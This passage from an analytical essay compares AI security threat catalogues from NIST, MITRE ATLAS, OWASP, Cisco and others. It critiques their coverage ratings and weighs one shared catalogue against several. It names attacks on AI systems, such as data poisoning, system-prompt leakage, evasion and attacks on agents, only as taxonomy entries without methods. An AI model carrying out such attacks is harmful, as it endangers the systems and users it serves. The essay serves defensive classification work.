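The compilers read one another's work, so this agreement doesn't independently confirm that they chose the right attacks. Kiribuchi and colleagues say the NIST report and its sources played a substantial part in their analysis, and Huwyler used OWASP's frequency assessments to decide which threats to put first. If an early catalogue overlooked an attack, later compilers could easily have overlooked it too.

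Compilers can also use the same word differently. Golpayegani and colleagues had to reconcile two definitions of "risk". The EU's AI Act defines it by the probability and severity of harm, while the ISO standard they used defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which can be good or bad. A crosswalk that treated the two definitions as equivalent would be wrong.

The catalogues disagree most over accidents. Huwyler put 36 of his 133 incidents, or 27%, under "Unreliable Outputs", which he defines as failures without outside manipulation. NIST and MITRE would have no attack code for these incidents, while OWASP and Cisco each have an entry for misinformation that could cover many of them. A crosswalk can't fix this because such failures are outside what NIST and MITRE set out to classify.

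European bodies have drawn the boundary differently again. The 2020 AI threat landscape from ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, covers accidental damage, malfunctions, outages and disasters as well as deliberate attacks. Huwyler credits it with broadening the scope to data quality and supply chains but finds it descriptive rather than practical. ETSI, a European standards body for telecommunications, has an "AI threat ontology", which defines terms, and a separate set of baseline security requirements. A company can use those requirements as a checklist, but not to classify incidents.

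ISO/IEC 27090, from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, also gives guidance on security threats to AI systems. The four main catalogues are free to read, but ISO sells its standards, which makes its definitions harder to copy into a public crosswalk. A customer's contract may still require a company to follow those definitions.

The catalogues also differ in the evidence they require for an entry. NIST relies mainly on published research, and its 2025 report has more than 400 references. MITRE accepts attacks that researchers have only shown to be feasible, and labels them as such. OWASP combines expert opinion with incident records. Chang and colleagues criticise ATLAS for relying on documented attacks rather than anticipating new ones, and want their own framework, Cisco's, to extend to humanoid robots and wearable devices. Someone designing a robot for sale in three years may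 need such entries now. An insurer setting this year's premiums might reasonably want to ignore them, but Cisco's codes don't distinguish them from other entries.

Only OWASP ranks its entries. Cisco leaves each organisation to set its own priorities. *CORTEX* (Muhammad, Yow and colleagues, 2025) proposes scoring every vulnerability by its likelihood, its impact and the setting in which a company uses the system, so the same weakness could rank near the top for a hospital and near the bottom for a game. OWASP's ranking is the same for every organisation, but using it requires no calculation.

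Catalogue compilers also disagree about whether attacks on agents need a separate list and whether harmful content belongs in the same catalogue as attacks. The catalogues can still be mapped onto each other, but these disagreements mean fewer entries can be linked as equal.

### Cisco's coverage table

In December 2025, Chang and colleagues published a table that rates their own framework and its competitors on seven dimensions. The version below leaves out their ratings of guidelines from AI companies.

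| Dimension | ATLAS | NIST | OWASP | Cisco |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content safety | No | Partial | No | Yes |
| AI security | Yes | Partial | Yes | Yes |
| Lifecycle scope | Partial | Yes | Partial | Yes |
| Multi-agent/tools | No | Partial | Partial | Yes |
| Multi-modal | No | Partial | No | Yes |
| Supply chain | Partial | Partial | Partial | Yes |
| Unified integration | No | Partial | No | Yes |

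The "No" for ATLAS on agents and tools contradicts the published record. MITRE had added techniques for attacks on agents that September. By 5 November, MITRE's definition of its new Lateral Movement tactic also described AI agents as valuable targets because they often have more permissions than ordinary users.

The rating may be low because Chang and colleagues finished their assessment before September; they don't state which version of ATLAS they examined. But even before then, ATLAS had an entry for compromised language model plugins, which are a kind of tool. Their appendix mentions gaps in "agentic system orchestration", so they may also have been thinking mainly of several agents working together. That would justify a low rating, but the dimension also includes tools, so the lowest fair rating would have been "Partial".

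ATLAS's "No" is harder to defend because Chang and colleagues gave NIST a "Partial" for a report that covers agent security in less than a page and has no codes specific to agents. ATLAS has several techniques specific to agents, yet it was the only competitor to get a "No". Even the AI companies' guidelines got "Partial". Chang and colleagues don't explain what separates the three ratings, so readers can't check how they reached this result.

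The rating of OWASP's content safety coverage has a similar problem. The table lists it as "No", but the appendix describes it as limited, which would normally mean "Partial". The appendix is more accurate, because OWASP's 2025 list has an entry for misinformation.

The choice of dimensions also favours Cisco. Content safety, lifecycle, agents and tools, and multiple kinds of input all come from the design principles that Chang and colleagues set for their own framework, and "unified integration" describes what they were trying to build. It would be just as fair to compare the catalogues on recorded cases, labels for the strength of evidence, and links to countermeasures. ATLAS would get "Yes" on all three. Cisco's framework would do much worse, because it has no evidence labels and Chang and colleagues say that its first release doesn't comprehensively capture controls.

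Other compilers rate their own work generously too. Huwyler claims that his taxonomy has better coverage than ATLAS, OWASP's list and ENISA's report. But he names unreliable outputs and biases as the most common failures in one section of his paper and misuse in another, which is a reason for some caution about his results. Muhammad and colleagues say that ATLAS and OWASP's list offer only partial visibility, then present their own taxonomy.

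Kiribuchi and colleagues also compare other catalogues with their own list, but their method is easier to check because they name the attacks they couldn't find in each one. A reader can look for property inference in ATLAS, for example, and see whether they were right. For a fairer test, someone with no catalogue of their own could choose a set of incidents, state which edition of each catalogue they used, and publish the code they assigned to each incident or the reason they found none.

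### One common catalogue or several

The simplest argument for a common catalogue is the number of crosswalks needed without one. Mapping every pair of n catalogues takes n(n − 1)/2 crosswalks, so four catalogues need six. The MIT AI Risk Repository identified 74 frameworks for AI risk, which would need 2,701. Someone would also have to check each crosswalk when either publisher released a new edition.

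Linking every catalogue to a single hub reduces the work to n − 1 crosswalks, or 73 for those 74 frameworks. NIST takes roughly this approach. Other organisations map their documents to a NIST publication, and Scarfone and colleagues hope the results will eventually form one connected system. But anything without a place in the hub gets lost. For example, ATLAS has techniques for opening accounts and gathering information about a victim, but NIST's attack index has no entries for them. Converting through a hub also means chaining two links, which is safe only for some relations.

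A common catalogue would avoid these conversions, and investigators would have only one set of definitions to learn. Figures from different companies would be easier to compare, though two people might still code the same incident differently. Vendors could also stop maintaining several sets of labels for the same test.

However, someone would have to decide what the common catalogue classifies. If it listed only attacks, it would leave out accidents and the weaknesses that developers need to fix. If it listed everything, analysts would have to decide whether to classify an event as an attack, a weakness or a harm, unless the catalogue recorded each separately. Developers with little time would still want a short list, so OWASP or someone else would probably write one.

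Agreement would also take time. Golpayegani and colleagues concluded that an exhaustive, commonly agreed taxonomy was "not practical" for their project, because so much work already existed and the people affected would have to agree on the result. The researchers took AIRO and VAIR to a W3C community group that maintains a data protection vocabulary, and its members accepted the concepts by consensus. Even so, the researchers found only two studies that had reused AIRO through that vocabulary.

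Direct reuse was more common but still limited. Golpayegani and colleagues analysed 63 works citing AIRO, of which 22 reused it and 36 cited it as related work. For VAIR, 8 of 58 works reused it. Researchers may have had good reasons to build something else, but publishing a shared vocabulary doesn't seem to be enough to get people to use it.

New "unified" catalogues can increase fragmentation. Cisco's framework, Huwyler's nine domains and the 29 vulnerability groups of Muhammad and colleagues, all published in 2025, were meant to reduce it, but each gave analysts another set of categories to compare with the rest. Publishing typed links between existing catalogues would do more to reduce fragmentation than starting another one.

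With several catalogues, one compiler can add a new attack without waiting for the others to agree, and comparisons reveal gaps, as the Japanese tables did for ATLAS. Users can also switch to another catalogue if a publisher loses funding or makes a bad change. These benefits are greatest for new attacks, where nobody yet knows which definition will work best. They are much smaller for membership inference, which researchers have studied for years and the catalogues already define in nearly the same way.

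As a reasonable compromise, the publishers could agree on definitions for a small core of well-understood attacks and leave the rest to their separate catalogues. Each publisher could keep its own codes, categories and ranking, and mark its core entries as equal to, broader than or narrower than the shared definitions. Data poisoning, membership inference and system-prompt leakage would be good places to start. Evasion would need more discussion first, because Cisco would have to rename its objective or explain how it differs from what NIST and MITRE mean by the word.
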